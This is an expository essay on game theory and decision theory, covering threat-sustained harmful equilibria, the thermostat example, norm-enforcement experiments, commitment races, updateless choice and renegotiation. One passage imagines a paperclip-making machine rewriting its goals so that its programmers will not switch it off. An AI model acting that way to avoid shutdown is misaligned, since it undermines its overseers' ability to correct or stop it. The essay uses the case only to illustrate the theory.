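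One solution is to punish those who fail to punish. Suppose members of a large group can harm one another as in the harm game, and anyone who fails to punish will face D. A member loses 2 by punishing and 10 by being punished, so each member prefers to punish. Whoever must punish a member for failing to do so faces the same choice, with the same losses, and so does whoever must punish that person for failing in turn. A single rule can cover all these cases: do what the rule requires, and punish anyone who doesn't.

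Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, studied this idea in an evolutionary setting where more successful strategies spread. Once nearly everyone complies, punishes those who don't comply, and punishes those who don't punish, an individual does worse by omitting any of the three, as long as the punishment is severe enough. This holds whatever behavior is required, hence the "(or anything else)" in the title. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, take the theory to imply that sufficiently potent punishment can establish any norm, "no matter how foolish".

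Such a rule is also easy to maintain. If everybody complies, nobody has to punish, so no member loses the 2 that punishing would take. Their only loss comes from the required behaviour itself, which gives each member −4 in the harm game.

Under the thermostat rule, players already punish anyone who fails to punish. After a departure, the required setting is 100. A player who refuses and chooses 30 makes that round 0.7 degrees cooler, but the refusal counts as another departure and leads to a further round at 100 instead of 99, so the player loses 0.3 overall. Players therefore punish someone for making the room more comfortable because the others will punish them if they don't.

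Players can still drop this rule without losing anything, as they can with any threat that responds only to actions. If 31 players privately decide to choose 99 whatever happens, and one of the remaining 69 turns its dial down to 30 and leaves it there, only 68 are left to punish it. They raise the average by 0.68 degrees, while the departing player lowers it by 0.69. The threat would no longer work, but nobody would find out until someone turned down a dial.

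Programs that compare texts don't have this weakness, since removing the threat changes the text and triggers D.

### Whether such a state would ever begin

The folk theorem and Tennenholtz's theorem show only that players already in a harmful equilibrium have no reason to leave it unilaterally. They don't explain how the equilibrium forms, which is the subject of the usual objection to the thermostat example. According to that objection, nobody would start at 99, because all the players want the same thing, each can contribute by turning down a dial, and a short conversation would be enough for them to agree on 30. The objection is reasonable, and *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* concedes that game theory has little to offer on how people would arrive at a rule that sustains such an equilibrium. It refers the question to behavioural economics and sociology.

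A small extension of the harm game shows how the two questions can have different answers. Suppose each player can submit either the hurtful program above or a peaceful version: "if your text equals mine, do nothing; otherwise devastate". If the texts differ, both programs play D.

| | Peaceful text | Hurtful text |
|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful text** | 0, 0 | −12, −12 |
| **Hurtful text** | −12, −12 | −4, −4 |

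Each text is the best reply to itself. If a player thinks the other will submit the hurtful text with probability q, it expects −12q from the peaceful text and −4q − 12(1 − q) from the hurtful one. The hurtful text is better only if q is greater than 0.6. Two players who know only the payoffs have no reason to think q is that high, and they would probably choose the peaceful text. But if everyone has used the hurtful text for years, each player can be nearly certain the other will use it again, so submitting it is the best choice, even for a player who would never have introduced it.

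A commenter on *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* ran an informal computer simulation of the thermostat game and published the code, though no one appears to have reviewed the test. Each simulated player used one of four strategies: always choose 30, always choose 100, choose at random, or follow the rule that requires 99. At every step, a player kept its strategy with probability 7/8 and otherwise picked a new one, favoring strategies that had earned better rewards. In all ten runs, every player settled on 30 within 10,000 steps.

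The simulation suggests that players who learn by trial and error are unlikely to drift into the bad state. It is weaker evidence about whether they could leave it, because they started with random strategies. Only about a quarter of them would have followed the rule at first, and in almost every round someone would have been below the required setting. Those who followed the rule would therefore have chosen 100 whatever any one player did, so nobody had to fear punishment for turning down a dial. Another commenter asked how long the players would take to escape if they all began in the bad state. The simulation's author explained which line of code to change but did not report a result. Escape might well be quick, since about a dozen players reconsider at each step and two departures are enough to defeat the punishment.

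The same discussion includes suggestions about how a group might end up at 99 without anyone wanting it. The room might once have been freezing, so that high settings helped everyone and punishing low ones made sense. If conditions then changed slowly, and the rule forbade people to discuss it, the punishments could outlast their purpose. Or a ruler might have imposed the rule by force. In both stories, somebody had a reason to introduce the threats, but the threats later sustained themselves without that reason.

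### Experiments on harmful and unpopular norms

Abbink and colleagues tested whether people would use punishment to support a practice that made their group poorer. They divided 232 students in Melbourne into 58 groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, every student received 30 units of money and could contribute up to 20 of them to a group account. In the harmful version of the game, each unit contributed paid 0.2 to every member of the group, including the contributor. The contributor therefore lost 0.8, the other three gained 0.6 between them, and the group lost 0.2. In a neutral version, each unit paid 0.25 to every member, so the group broke even.

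In half of the groups, members could also punish each other. After seeing what the others had contributed, a member could spend 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. The option to punish changed contributions a lot.

| Average contribution per round | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful game | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Neutral game | 1.6 | 5.6 |

The extra 2.7 units per round in the harmful game cost each student 10.8 units over the experiment, in addition to what they spent on punishing and lost by being punished. People who contributed more than the others in their group did most of the punishing, and people who contributed less received most of it. Of the students who could punish, 72% did so at least once.

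Many students seem to have believed that contributing was the right thing to do. In a second experiment, Abbink and colleagues showed the instructions for the harmful game to 115 people and paid them for guessing the most common rating others would give each possible contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Some also saw the record of a group with punishment, and the more that group had punished, the more strongly they disapproved of contributing nothing. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that some students in the first experiment may instead have used penalties to extort contributions, which would bring the experiment even closer to blackmail.

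These results are better evidence that punishment sustains a behaviour than that it starts one. Contributions were fairly high at the start of every version of the game, so the students apparently arrived already inclined to contribute. Contributions then faded without punishment but lasted with it, even though the students never learned who had penalised whom and so could not punish anyone for failing to punish.

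The experiment still differs from the thermostat example. A student who contributes nothing leaves the others slightly poorer, which gives them some reason for resentment, whereas a player who turns down a thermostat benefits everyone. The harm in the experiment was also modest, as 10.8 units is less than 2% of the 600 that each student received, and average contributions remained far below the maximum of 20.

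Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, studied people who enforce norms they don't believe in. In their first study, 52 students tasted three samples of non-alcoholic wine, two of them identical and the third containing vinegar. Before giving a rating, each student saw the ratings of four other tasters, who were in fact simulated. These tasters rated one of the identical samples much lower than the other, and on the whole even lower than the sample with vinegar. After the student responded, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with the group by rating the identical samples equally.

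The students then graded one another's ability to judge wine, either publicly or anonymously. About half of them had gone along with the group by rating one of the identical samples lower. These students graded the dissenter below the tasters who had agreed with the group when the grades were public, but preferred the dissenter when the grades were anonymous. Students who hadn't gone along preferred the dissenter in both cases.

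A second study with 76 students replaced the wine with an academic text written to be unintelligible, which the experimenters attributed to a distinguished Harvard professor. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, the students gave the text an average grade of 1.56 in private and 2.73 in public, after simulated readers had praised it. Those who praised it publicly were again harder on a dissenter when others could see their grades.

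Willer and colleagues explain this as an attempt to look sincere. People who conform only under pressure worry that others will notice, so they criticise dissenters to look like true believers. In a third study, 45 students guessed how much somebody who had publicly praised the text really liked it. The average guess was 7.73 out of 10 if that person had also given a critic a low grade, and 6.31 otherwise. If enforcement has this effect, a group doesn't need an explicit rule against failing to punish, because members who stay silent already risk looking insincere.

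An unpopular norm would be much harder to dislodge if people punished anyone who spoke against it. When people conform only because they wrongly believe that everyone else approves, the norm can collapse as soon as one person speaks up, as in Hans Christian Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes." In the wine study, the students who had conformed gave the person who spoke up lower ratings in public.

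But participants in these studies lost nothing by criticising the dissenter, and Willer and colleagues expect that people would do it less if they stood to lose something. The norm also had to be somewhat plausible. In a pilot with 18 participants, the simulated tasters praised the wine that had vinegar in it, and the participants didn't go along. The pretence may be easier to detect outside the laboratory. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2019), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, cite accounts in which audiences quickly suspected that people were enforcing a norm to hide their own deviance.

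The studies couldn't show how a consensus would form, because simulated tasters and readers supplied it. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) had earlier addressed that question with a computer model in which a very small number of true believers could set off a cascade. People who privately disagreed first conformed and then, to prove their sincerity, pressured others to conform too. The outcome resembles mutually harmful blackmail, since everyone does best to conform and enforce while the others do, but everyone would prefer that nobody did either. In another version, people who conformed could gradually come to believe in the norm. The norm then collapsed, perhaps because sincere believers no longer had anything to prove by enforcing it.

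## Why unconstrained later versions make it possible

The students who marked down a dissenter lost nothing by it, but a player who plays D in the harm game lowers its own payoff by 2. The punishment comes after the departure it was supposed to prevent, so an agent that reconsidered then would do nothing. Threats can therefore keep two agents at H,H only if their *later versions*, the same agents at a later time, follow rules they wouldn't choose for themselves.

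Later versions of an agent are unconstrained when an earlier version can give them any rule to follow, including one that calls for a pointless punishment that also harms the punisher. Decision theorists have discussed parts of this idea, but there seems to be no standard statement of the claim that mutually harmful blackmail depends on unconstrained later versions. The two-stage game below is a reconstruction of that claim, with invented numbers.

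### A two-stage harm game

Each player in the harm game can be divided into an early version and a later one. The early versions choose at the same time, and each can do nothing (N) or hurt the other side (H). The later versions see both choices, and each then does nothing or devastates the other side (D). The losses from H and D are the same as before and add up over the two stages. Both versions of a player care about the same total.

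Suppose first that each later version does whatever is best for it at the time. Choosing D would lower its payoff by 2 and bring nothing in return, because the game has no third stage (endless repetition would change this). Both later versions therefore do nothing, whatever happened in the first stage. The early versions can work this out, so D is no longer a threat even though it is still available, and neither has a reason to give up 1 by choosing H. Both choose N and get 0.

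Now suppose each early version can leave its later version any rule, and the later version will follow it. Both early versions choose H and leave the rule "play D if the other side chose N, and do nothing if it chose H". Nobody plays D, and each player gets −4. An early version that chose N instead would get −3 in the first stage and lose 10 in the second, for a total of −13. This meets the harm, stability and threat conditions, although the payoffs are the same as in the first case.

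The later versions don't have to be reliable. If a player expects the other side's later version to follow its rule with probability r, choosing N yields −3 − 10r on average. That is worse than the −4 from choosing H whenever r is above 0.1, so slightly more than a one-in-ten chance of punishment is enough to keep the player at H.

Both players need this power over their later versions. If only the row player has it, its threat can still keep the column player at H, but nobody is threatening the row player, so its best choice is N. The row player then gets −3 and the column player −1. The row player's threat has made the column player hurt it, and it would have got 0 by making no threat.

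### What small errors do to a threat

A player in the second case loses nothing by keeping its threat as long as the other side always chooses H, but it does lose if the other side makes mistakes. Suppose an early version that means to choose H accidentally chooses N with a small probability e. The other side's later version then has to carry out its threat occasionally, at an average loss of 2e. It gains nothing by doing so, because its opponent's policy is already fixed and the accidents are just as frequent whether or not it punishes them.

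If e is 1%, a player who keeps the threat gets −4.08 on average, and a player who drops it gets −4.06. This tiny difference breaks the equilibrium, because each player would rather give its later version the rule "do nothing". Once one of them has done so, the other can choose N without being punished.

A policy-conditioned threat removes this way out. Suppose the later versions can see both the first-stage choices and each other's rules, and both players leave the rule "D if the other side chose N or left a different rule, and nothing otherwise". With e still at 1%, the average payoffs are as follows.

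| What the player does | If the other side punishes only actions | If the other side also punishes a different rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses H, keeps its threat | −4.08 | −4.08 |
| Chooses H, drops its threat | −4.06 | −13.96 |
| Chooses N, drops its threat | −12.97 | −12.97 |

Punishing accidents still takes 0.02 from each player on average, but a player who tries to avoid that loss now loses almost 10. Keeping the threat is the best reply at any error rate below about 82%. The players could also forgive accidents and punish only a player who adopts a different rule. The threat would be just as strong, and each player would get −3.96 because an accidental N spares both sides some harm.

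*The Blackmail Equation* includes a threat of this type. The baron declares that he will reveal the affair if the countess doesn't pay, or if she tries to stop him from blackmailing her. The second condition targets her policy, and she answers with a policy of never paying if he blackmails her.

Threats that compare texts also react to accidental changes, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof "very brittle". Suppose copying errors make the two rules differ with probability m even when both players intend to leave the same one. If the rules differ, both later versions play D and each player gets −16, so each player's average payoff is −4 − 12m. A player who gives up and chooses N gets −13, which is at least as good only if copying errors spoil at least three attempts in four. Brittleness therefore makes the blackmail more harmful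 without making it much easier to leave.

The case against action-conditioned threats is less secure than the table suggests, because it depends on which errors are likely. Vanessa Kosoy ran into this difficulty with the "metathreat" games in *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (2015). In these games, two programs that always defect can be in equilibrium, even though other programs would do equally well against a defector and better against everyone else. The usual test for ruling out such equilibria by assuming small errors, called *trembling-hand* stability, accepts an equilibrium if it survives at least one pattern of errors, and Kosoy noted that one can construct patterns that preserve bad outcomes.

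The harm game has such a pattern. Suppose the other side has, with small probability f, left a rule that punishes a player for dropping its threat. A player who drops its threat saves about 2e and loses about 10f, so it keeps the threat if f is more than a fifth of e. If accidents happen 1% of the time, f only has to be more than 0.2%. Two players may therefore both keep threats that respond only to actions, merely because each suspects the other of punishing a dropped threat.

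### Binding a later version

People often try to bind their later selves for reasons unrelated to threats. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an introduction to the subject, begins with *dynamic inconsistency*, or conflicting desires over time. Many people discount future rewards in a way that changes the relative value of two rewards as they get closer, which is one explanation for why they set an alarm at night and snooze it in the morning. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes coercion as the conceptually simplest remedy. Someone who wants to get up at six, but knows they will prefer to sleep in, can arrange in advance to be forced to get up.

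The later version in the harm game wants the same total payoff as the early version and has no such weakness of will. The two disagree only because the early version can still influence what the other side does in the first stage, while the later version acts after that stage is over.

Many decision theorists nevertheless count the disagreement as a fault. Abram Demski, who studies how agents can trust their successors, treats an agent as a series of moments that may or may not trust one another. Demski's *Understanding Trust* describes a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one as "in some sense inconsistent". By this standard, an agent that would pay in the first stage to stop itself from reconsidering in the second has a defective way of making decisions.

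*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* makes the same recommendations but presents them as "cooperating with your past self", which it separates from the question of which action is best now. On this view, a later version that plays D gives up 2 to cooperate with its earlier self. The punishment then looks more like a favour than a requirement of rationality, and one could reasonably ask whether a past self that agreed to H,H deserves it.

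Binding a later version may also be difficult. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* compares an AI that builds its successor with one that tries to cooperate with another AI. In both cases, the AI needs to know that the other system will act as it wants, but it can't fully understand a system as powerful and complex as itself. This doubt is a weak protection against threats, however, because a player in the two-stage game stays at H even if it thinks the punishment is only 15% likely.

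An early version might change what its later version wants instead of leaving it a rule. Suppose that a machine wants only to make paperclips, and its programmers can switch it off. It could promise to look after their welfare, but they know that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. If it visibly rewrites its goals so that it cares about them, they may leave it running, and it can expect to make more paperclips than it otherwise would. A player in the harm game could use the same method to make a threat. If it gave its later version a satisfaction worth 3 from punishing, D would yield a net gain of 1, and a later version that did whatever was best for it at the time would play D. The good result in the first case therefore assumes that early versions can't choose their later versions' preferences.

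### The case for leaving the decision open

The opposite approach is to bind later versions as little as possible because they know more. A pseudonymous researcher, Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, a series of essays on making updateless choice practical to compute, gives an argument for this. Let V(A) be the payoff that the later version will expect from an action A once it has learned more, and let E be the early version's expectation, averaged over everything the later version might learn. The later version will choose the action with the highest V, and the highest V is at least as high as V(A) for any particular action. It follows that

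E[max V(A)] ≥ max E[V(A)].

The left side is what the early version can expect if it waits, and the right side is what it can expect from the best action it could fix in advance.

Suppose there is a one in four chance that D would destroy a weapon about to be used against the player, making D worth 6. Otherwise D loses the usual 2. A rule of always playing D is worth ¼ × 6 − ¾ × 2 = 0 on average, the same as never playing it. A later version that first finds out whether D would destroy such a weapon can play D only when it helps, which is worth ¼ × 6 = 1.5 on average.

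The argument also needs an assumption that Diffractor singles out as the "most critical and dubious" step. For every action A,

expected payoff of committing to A now ≤ expected value of the later version's estimate of A, if the decision waits.

In other words, an action must not lose value merely because the agent chooses it later. Diffractor identifies two cases in which it does. In the first, an opponent can see commitments made now but isn't clever enough to predict the later version's decision. A signed pledge would influence this opponent, but an equally firm decision the agent has yet to make would not. In the second, the early version has reason to think the later version will misjudge the consequences of its actions, as when somebody hands over their car keys before drinking.

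A blackmailer can deliberately cause the first failure with a policy-conditioned threat. Suppose the other side will devastate any player that hasn't committed to the required rule by the end of the first stage. A player who commits gets −4, and a player who keeps its options open gets at most −13. Committing is therefore better by at least 9, far more than the 1.5 that waiting was worth in the weapon example. The argument for deferring to a better-informed later self is sound when nobody reacts to the deferring, but a blackmailer who can read policies does react to it.

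Early versions are also in a poor position to write good rules. An agent that makes ten decisions in a row, with two possible actions each time and a yes-or-no observation between decisions, can face 1,023 different situations. It therefore has 2¹⁰²³ policies to choose from, a number with 308 digits. Comparing even a few of them requires calculations, and the results are new information too. Diffractor calls these results *unplanned observations*, because the agent reacts to them without having decided beforehand how to. The agent could try to plan for them too, but that would take further calculations.

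Diffractor proposes a compromise procedure. The agent uses its current beliefs to judge an action's future effects. To judge how the action bears on what others did earlier because they predicted it, the agent uses the beliefs of its most recent past version that could still make commitments and had not yet seen the result. Parfit's hitchhiker, once home, would use the beliefs he had in the desert about whether being willing to pay would get him a ride. Earlier versions would only have postponed the decision until they knew more, and later ones would treat the ride as already settled. The procedure also corrects for cases in which an early commitment has effects that a later decision lacks.

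Under this procedure, past beliefs don't fully determine what the agent does. If the immediate consequences of keeping a promise turn out to be far worse than the agent foresaw, they can outweigh the reasons for keeping it. Diffractor gives the example of a promise made when one life was at stake, which need not hold when the whole world is at stake.

That limit might not help much against a policy-conditioned threat. With accidents at 1%, the early version expects to punish once in a hundred games, whereas it would face D every time if it left the agreed rule. It would therefore keep the rule even if it lost far more than 2 by punishing. With the payoffs in the table, the break-even loss is 891. A later version could lose several hundred by punishing an accident and still be doing what its early version wanted, if the early version had foreseen a loss that large.

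Diffractor comes closest to discussing mutual blackmail when describing a "trap" for updateless agents, an environment that rewards the agent for following one particular policy and harshly punishes any deviation. If the agent thinks at the outset that it might be in such an environment, it may follow the policy forever, because no later observation can show that deviating would have been harmless at the start. Two agents that threaten each other over their policies put each other in this position.

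The trap works because changing what a policy prescribes in any situation, even one that never arises, is enough to bring on the punishment. Diffractor shows that this can't happen if the effects of separate changes add up. Suppose rewriting any single line of a rule raised the probability of D from 0 to 1. If the effects added up, rewriting two lines would raise it to 2, which is impossible. The total influence of all the lines on the probability of D would have to stay within limits, so most lines could have only a little influence. A program that compares texts avoids this limit because the first change has the full effect and the second adds nothing.

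### Commitment races and logical time

If a commitment works best on agents that haven't yet made their own, each agent has a reason to commit early. Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem in 2019 and called it *commitment races*. Each agent wants to commit before it finds out what the others have committed to, because an agent that finds out before committing may have no better option than to give way.

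The game of chicken shows how this goes wrong. With the payoffs used earlier, suppose a driver thinks that if she waits, the other driver will lock his steering wheel and she will have to swerve and get −1. If she locks hers immediately, she gets 1 if he hasn't locked his yet and −10 if he has. If q is the probability that he has, her expected payoff from locking is 1 − 11q, which is better than −1 as long as q is below 2/11, or about 18%. Two drivers who both reason this way and put q at 10% will lock their wheels, each expecting −0.1 on average, and each will get −10.

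Neither player gains by committing first in the harm game, because both want N,N. Races to commit are relevant because they could put threats in place that remain after their purpose is gone. If two agents also have something to divide, each might attach D to its demands, as in Schelling's combined games, before thinking about how their threats will interact. Most commitments made this hastily would conflict, as in chicken. Only those that happened to be best replies to each other could become self-stabilising.

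The order that matters in a race can be *logical time*, the order in which decisions depend on one another, rather than clock time. If two programs run on the same day in different cities and one bases its action on a prediction of the other, the predicted program is earlier in logical time. An agent can move earlier by settling its decision after only a little thought, so that others can discover the decision by reasoning about it. This is easier if the agent takes little computation to predict. The drawback is that the agent has thought less about what to do.

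Thinking can put an agent at a disadvantage even when it learns nothing new from outside. Suppose someone offers an agent a bet on the trillionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, the agent is asked to pay 100. If it is odd, the agent receives 1,000, but only if it would have paid had the digit been even. Before calculating the digit, an agent that thinks both cases equally likely values a policy of paying at ½ × 1,000 − ½ × 100 = 450. After calculating that the digit is even, it sees only a loss of 100. Similarly, an agent that thinks hard about a rival is running a rough simulation of that rival, and may discover a threat it would have been better off ignoring.

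### Whether updateless choice removes the problem

Martín Soto, who has worked on the question with Demski, argues that an updateless agent, which chooses its policy as if it had not yet learned anything, faces the same problem at an earlier stage. It has to decide in advance which of its actions may depend on which facts. A driver who swerves exactly when the other goes straight will never crash, but anyone who can see this policy will go straight and win. A driver who always goes straight can't be exploited like this, but will crash into any other driver with the same policy. The better policy depends on how many drivers of each type there are, and the agent has to estimate this before it lets what it learns about them affect its actions.

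Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use would not solve the problem, because that decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned, and others could exploit this dependence. If the decision didn't depend on what the agent had learned, the learning would have made no difference. The choice of what to respond to therefore depends on the agent's initial beliefs, and agents that begin with different beliefs may commit to conflicting policies.

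Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Getting better at Go helps an AI beat humans, but not copies of itself. Avoiding conflict with other agents may be like playing against a copy, because as one agent gets better at coordinating, the others could get better at gaining an advantage. This is only an analogy, and coordination differs from Go in that both sides can win. Soto also accepts that intelligent agents might find that most kinds of thinking are safe.

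Yudkowsky denies that updateless agents fear information. He argues that they react to each new fact as their past selves would have wanted, so learning can't harm them. He allows one exception, for another agent that perversely punishes people for having learned something, but adds that the punisher would lose by doing this and shouldn't be able to gain from it. Soto agrees that nobody needs to avoid learning, but replies that the difficulty is deciding what to do with the knowledge.

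Yudkowsky's exception is the important case for mutual blackmail. An agent that punishes another for leaving the wrong rule loses 2 whenever it carries out the punishment. But if the other agent would devastate it for not being prepared to punish, its best reply is to be prepared. Each agent's perverse policy makes the other's reasonable, so one can't assume that punishers will give up because punishing is unprofitable.

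Another reply is that an agent could stay updateless about what it observes but always act on the results of its own calculations. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and races to commit before thinking would end. However, it would turn down some favourable bets, such as the one on the digit of pi, once it had done the calculation. Soto questions whether observation and calculation can be sharply distinguished, and points out that other agents might keep exploiting those that respect the distinction. The person who proposed this policy was willing to accept some losses to avoid the confusion that comes from being updateless about logic.

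The earlier objection that "first" means nothing for agents whose code fixes their behaviour also applies to races. Soto agrees but replies that the agents don't know the outcome while they are still thinking. An agent that believes choosing a harsh policy makes a rival more likely to give way has a reason to choose it, even if, from the outside, its choice was already fixed. One participant in *Can a pre-commitment to not give in to blackmail be …*, a discussion of commitments meant to defeat other commitments, suggests that agents equally able to blackmail each other would in effect choose their outcome together. They might then agree to give each other what they want whenever this raises the average payoff, which in the harm game would mean N,N. But this requires them to reason about the choice jointly, and an agent that has already fixed its policy has no reason to do so.

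Commitments could also be temporary. Kosoy has suggested that they should have to expire after some finite time, while Demski hoped for a theory that doesn't need an arbitrary cutoff. They discussed letting agents choose the cutoff themselves, for instance by naming a time limit or a date on which they would choose one. In the two-stage harm game, a commitment that expires between the stages can't support a threat, because the later version of the agent is free to do nothing. But if agents may choose their own expiry dates, they can also use policy-conditioned threats to punish anyone who chooses an early one.

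## Requiring that threats be credible

Game theorists often assume that no agent can bind its later versions, so they disregard any threat that an agent wouldn't want to carry out when the time came. In the two-stage harm game, disregarding such threats was enough to bring both players back to doing nothing. It is much less effective when the game has no last stage.

The standard form of this requirement is *subgame perfection*. A subgame is what remains of a game after some sequence of moves, including sequences that nobody expects. A set of policies p is subgame-perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. After every history h, each agent i must satisfy

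uᵢ(p | h) ≥ uᵢ(q, p₋ᵢ | h) for every other policy q,

where uᵢ(p | h) is the agent's payoff from that point on if everybody follows p. An ordinary Nash equilibrium has to meet this condition only at the start of the game. Its policies can prescribe ruinous acts in situations that never arise, because those acts don't affect anyone's payoff.

### A known number of rounds

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the ten-round harm game, the players can hurt each other for nine rounds because each threatens to play D in the tenth if the other stops. Even a player who did nothing in all nine rounds would gain 9 but lose 10 in the tenth.

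That threat isn't credible, because no later round could make up for the loss of 2 from playing D. Both players therefore do nothing in the tenth round. The same backward reasoning that rules out cooperation in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma then rules out harm in all the earlier rounds. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to do nothing in every round, which gives each of them 0.

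The reasoning works because a single round of the harm game has only one Nash equilibrium. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) cites earlier results showing that threats can remain credible over a fixed number of rounds if a single round has several equilibria. If the last round were instead the choice between the peaceful and hurtful texts, where both 0,0 and −4,−4 are equilibria, the players could credibly threaten to finish with the worse one. The prospect of losing 4 would then deter a player from leaving H,H in an earlier round to gain 1.

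The players also have to be certain about each other. Suppose they play twelve rounds, and each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is an eccentric, who plays H in the first round and then plays D in every remaining round if the other player didn't also start with H. An ordinary player who starts with N gains 1 immediately but expects to lose 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 in each of the next eleven rounds, or 1.1 in total, so it starts with H instead. Two ordinary players will therefore hurt each other in the first round, although neither would carry out the eccentric's threat.

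Fudenberg and Maskin proved a much stronger result for two players. In a long enough game, an arbitrarily small chance that a player is irrational can sustain average payoffs close to any feasible pair above the punishment levels. Their construction requires the irrational players' threats only near the end of the game. That final stretch has a fixed length, so it is a negligible part of a very long game, and two players could spend almost all their time at H,H.

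But irrationality keeps the players at H,H only if each suspects the other of punishing peaceful behaviour. A player who suspected the other of punishing anyone who hurts people would have even more reason to do nothing. Fudenberg and Maskin accept that one may argue for or against an equilibrium based on the irrationality it requires. By that standard, the case for H,H is weak unless the players have already seen people punish each other for being peaceful.

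### Endless repetition

If no round is the last, the backward reasoning has no starting point. A player may then carry out a punishment because it expects something worse if it refuses.

The thermostat players are in this position. Let δ again be the weight of the next round relative to the present one. At the usual setting of 99, turning one dial down to 30 for a round cools that round by 0.69 degrees and makes the next 1 degree hotter. A player doesn't gain by this if

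0.69 ≤ δ × 1, so δ ≥ 0.69.

A player who refuses to join a punishment cools that round by 0.70 degrees, but again makes the next round 1 degree hotter. It has no reason to refuse if

0.70 ≤ δ × 1, so δ ≥ 0.70.

These two conditions are enough. By a general principle of dynamic programming, if a player can never gain by disobeying once and then returning to the rule, it can't gain by disobeying repeatedly either. The rule is therefore subgame-perfect whenever players value the next round at least 0.70 times as much as the present one.

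Requiring every threat to be credible barely raises the threshold for δ here. Without that requirement, the rule is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 0.69/0.99, or about 0.697.

If the normal setting is s, punishment makes the next round 100 − s degrees hotter, so the rule is subgame-perfect if δ is at least 0.70/(100 − s). At 90 degrees, the threshold is only 0.07, so even players who cared very little about the future could keep one another at that temperature. The threshold is 0.875 at 99.2 degrees and reaches 1 at 99.3, the punishment level. Sufficiently patient players can therefore sustain any temperature below 99.3 with credible threats.

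In the simplest proof of the folk theorem, the other players punish a deviator forever. That threat wouldn't be credible in the harm game, because a player who had to play D forever would gain 2 in every round by stopping. Suppose instead that after any departure from H,H, both players play D for one round and then go back to H,H. If either fails to play D, they start the punishment again.

A player who leaves H,H gains 1 but gets −12 instead of −4 in the next round, so it stays if 1 ≤ 8δ. During the punishment, which harms both players, a player who does nothing gets −10 instead of −12 but then faces another round of punishment at −12 instead of −4, so it carries out the punishment if 2 ≤ 8δ. Both conditions hold if δ is at least 1/4.

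This is an example of the method Fudenberg and Maskin used to prove the folk theorem for credible threats. For two players, they showed that any feasible payoffs strictly above both punishment levels can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. After a departure, both players hold each other to the punishment level for a fixed number of rounds, and any further departure restarts the count.

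Earlier proofs by Aumann and Shapley and by Rubinstein assumed that players don't discount the future. In those proofs, a player who refuses to punish faces a longer punishment, anyone who refuses to carry that out faces a longer one still, and so on. This approach can fail when players discount the future, because very distant rounds hardly matter to them, so lengthening a punishment can't make it arbitrarily severe. Restarting the same punishment instead of lengthening it avoids this problem.

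With three or more players, the theorem also requires that the set of feasible payoffs have as many dimensions as there are players, so that each player's payoff can vary separately. The players can then reward those who carried out a punishment without also rewarding the player they punished.

Fudenberg and Maskin show what can go wrong otherwise with a game in which three players each choose one of two options. All three get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so the punishment level is 0. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium pays less than 1/4 on average. Even if the players randomize, at least two of them must choose the same option with probability at least 1/2 each, so the third can match them both with probability at least 1/4. In an equilibrium worth less than 1/4, some player could therefore raise its payoff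 immediately by deviating. If that equilibrium were the worst one available, no credible punishment could be severe enough to deter the deviation.

The thermostat players also share a single payoff, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Their threats are still credible, because setting every dial to 100 holds all hundred players at or below the punishment level at once. No combination of choices does this to the three players in the matching game.

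### Agreeing to drop a punishment

Subgame perfection only rules out punishments that a single player would refuse to carry out while the others went ahead. After someone deviates in the thermostat game, a hundred players are about to make the room hotter, though all of them would rather not. If they could talk first, they might agree not to punish.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raise this problem for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. The players can keep cooperating by threatening to defect forever if either cheats. But after one cheats, both would do better to overlook it and keep cooperating. Farrell and Maskin find it inconsistent to suppose that players who believe cooperation is possible would give it up for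 good because one of them cheated once, even if they had planned to.

They propose two tests. A *continuation* consists of the policies the players follow after a particular history. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations is strictly better for every player than another. Otherwise, the players could agree to switch to the better one. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is also *strongly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations is strictly worse for every player than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

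The threat to defect forever fails the weak test because each player gets 0 from mutual defection and 2 from mutual cooperation. The players can instead use a punishment that passes, in which the cheat has to cooperate for a while as the other player defects, and then both cooperate again. In each round of punishment the cheat gets −1 and the other player gets 3, so the other player, who would have to agree to drop the punishment, prefers to continue it.

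The thermostat rule fails the weak test. After a player departs from the rule, all hundred players would be better off going straight back to 99 than spending a round at 100 first, so they would agree to skip the punishment.

Changing the punishment wouldn't help. Because the players share one payoff, they all prefer the same one of any two continuations with different payoffs. An equilibrium can therefore pass the weak test only if all its continuations have the same payoff. But then a player's current choice doesn't affect its future payoff, so it has no reason to choose any setting except 30. The only outcome that passes the test is 30 degrees in every round.

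Farrell and Maskin defined their tests for two players and doubted that they suited games with more, because a smaller group might renegotiate among themselves. This possibility makes the bad outcome in the thermostat game even less secure, since two players are enough to escape it.

H,H also passes this test in the repeated harm game. The test rules out the punishment in which both players play D, since −12 is worse for both than −4, but the players can instead use one that harms only the offender. After a player departs from H,H, it does nothing for one round while the other plays D. Both then return to H,H. If the offender acts during the punishment round, its punishment starts again, and if the punisher doesn't play D, the players swap roles.

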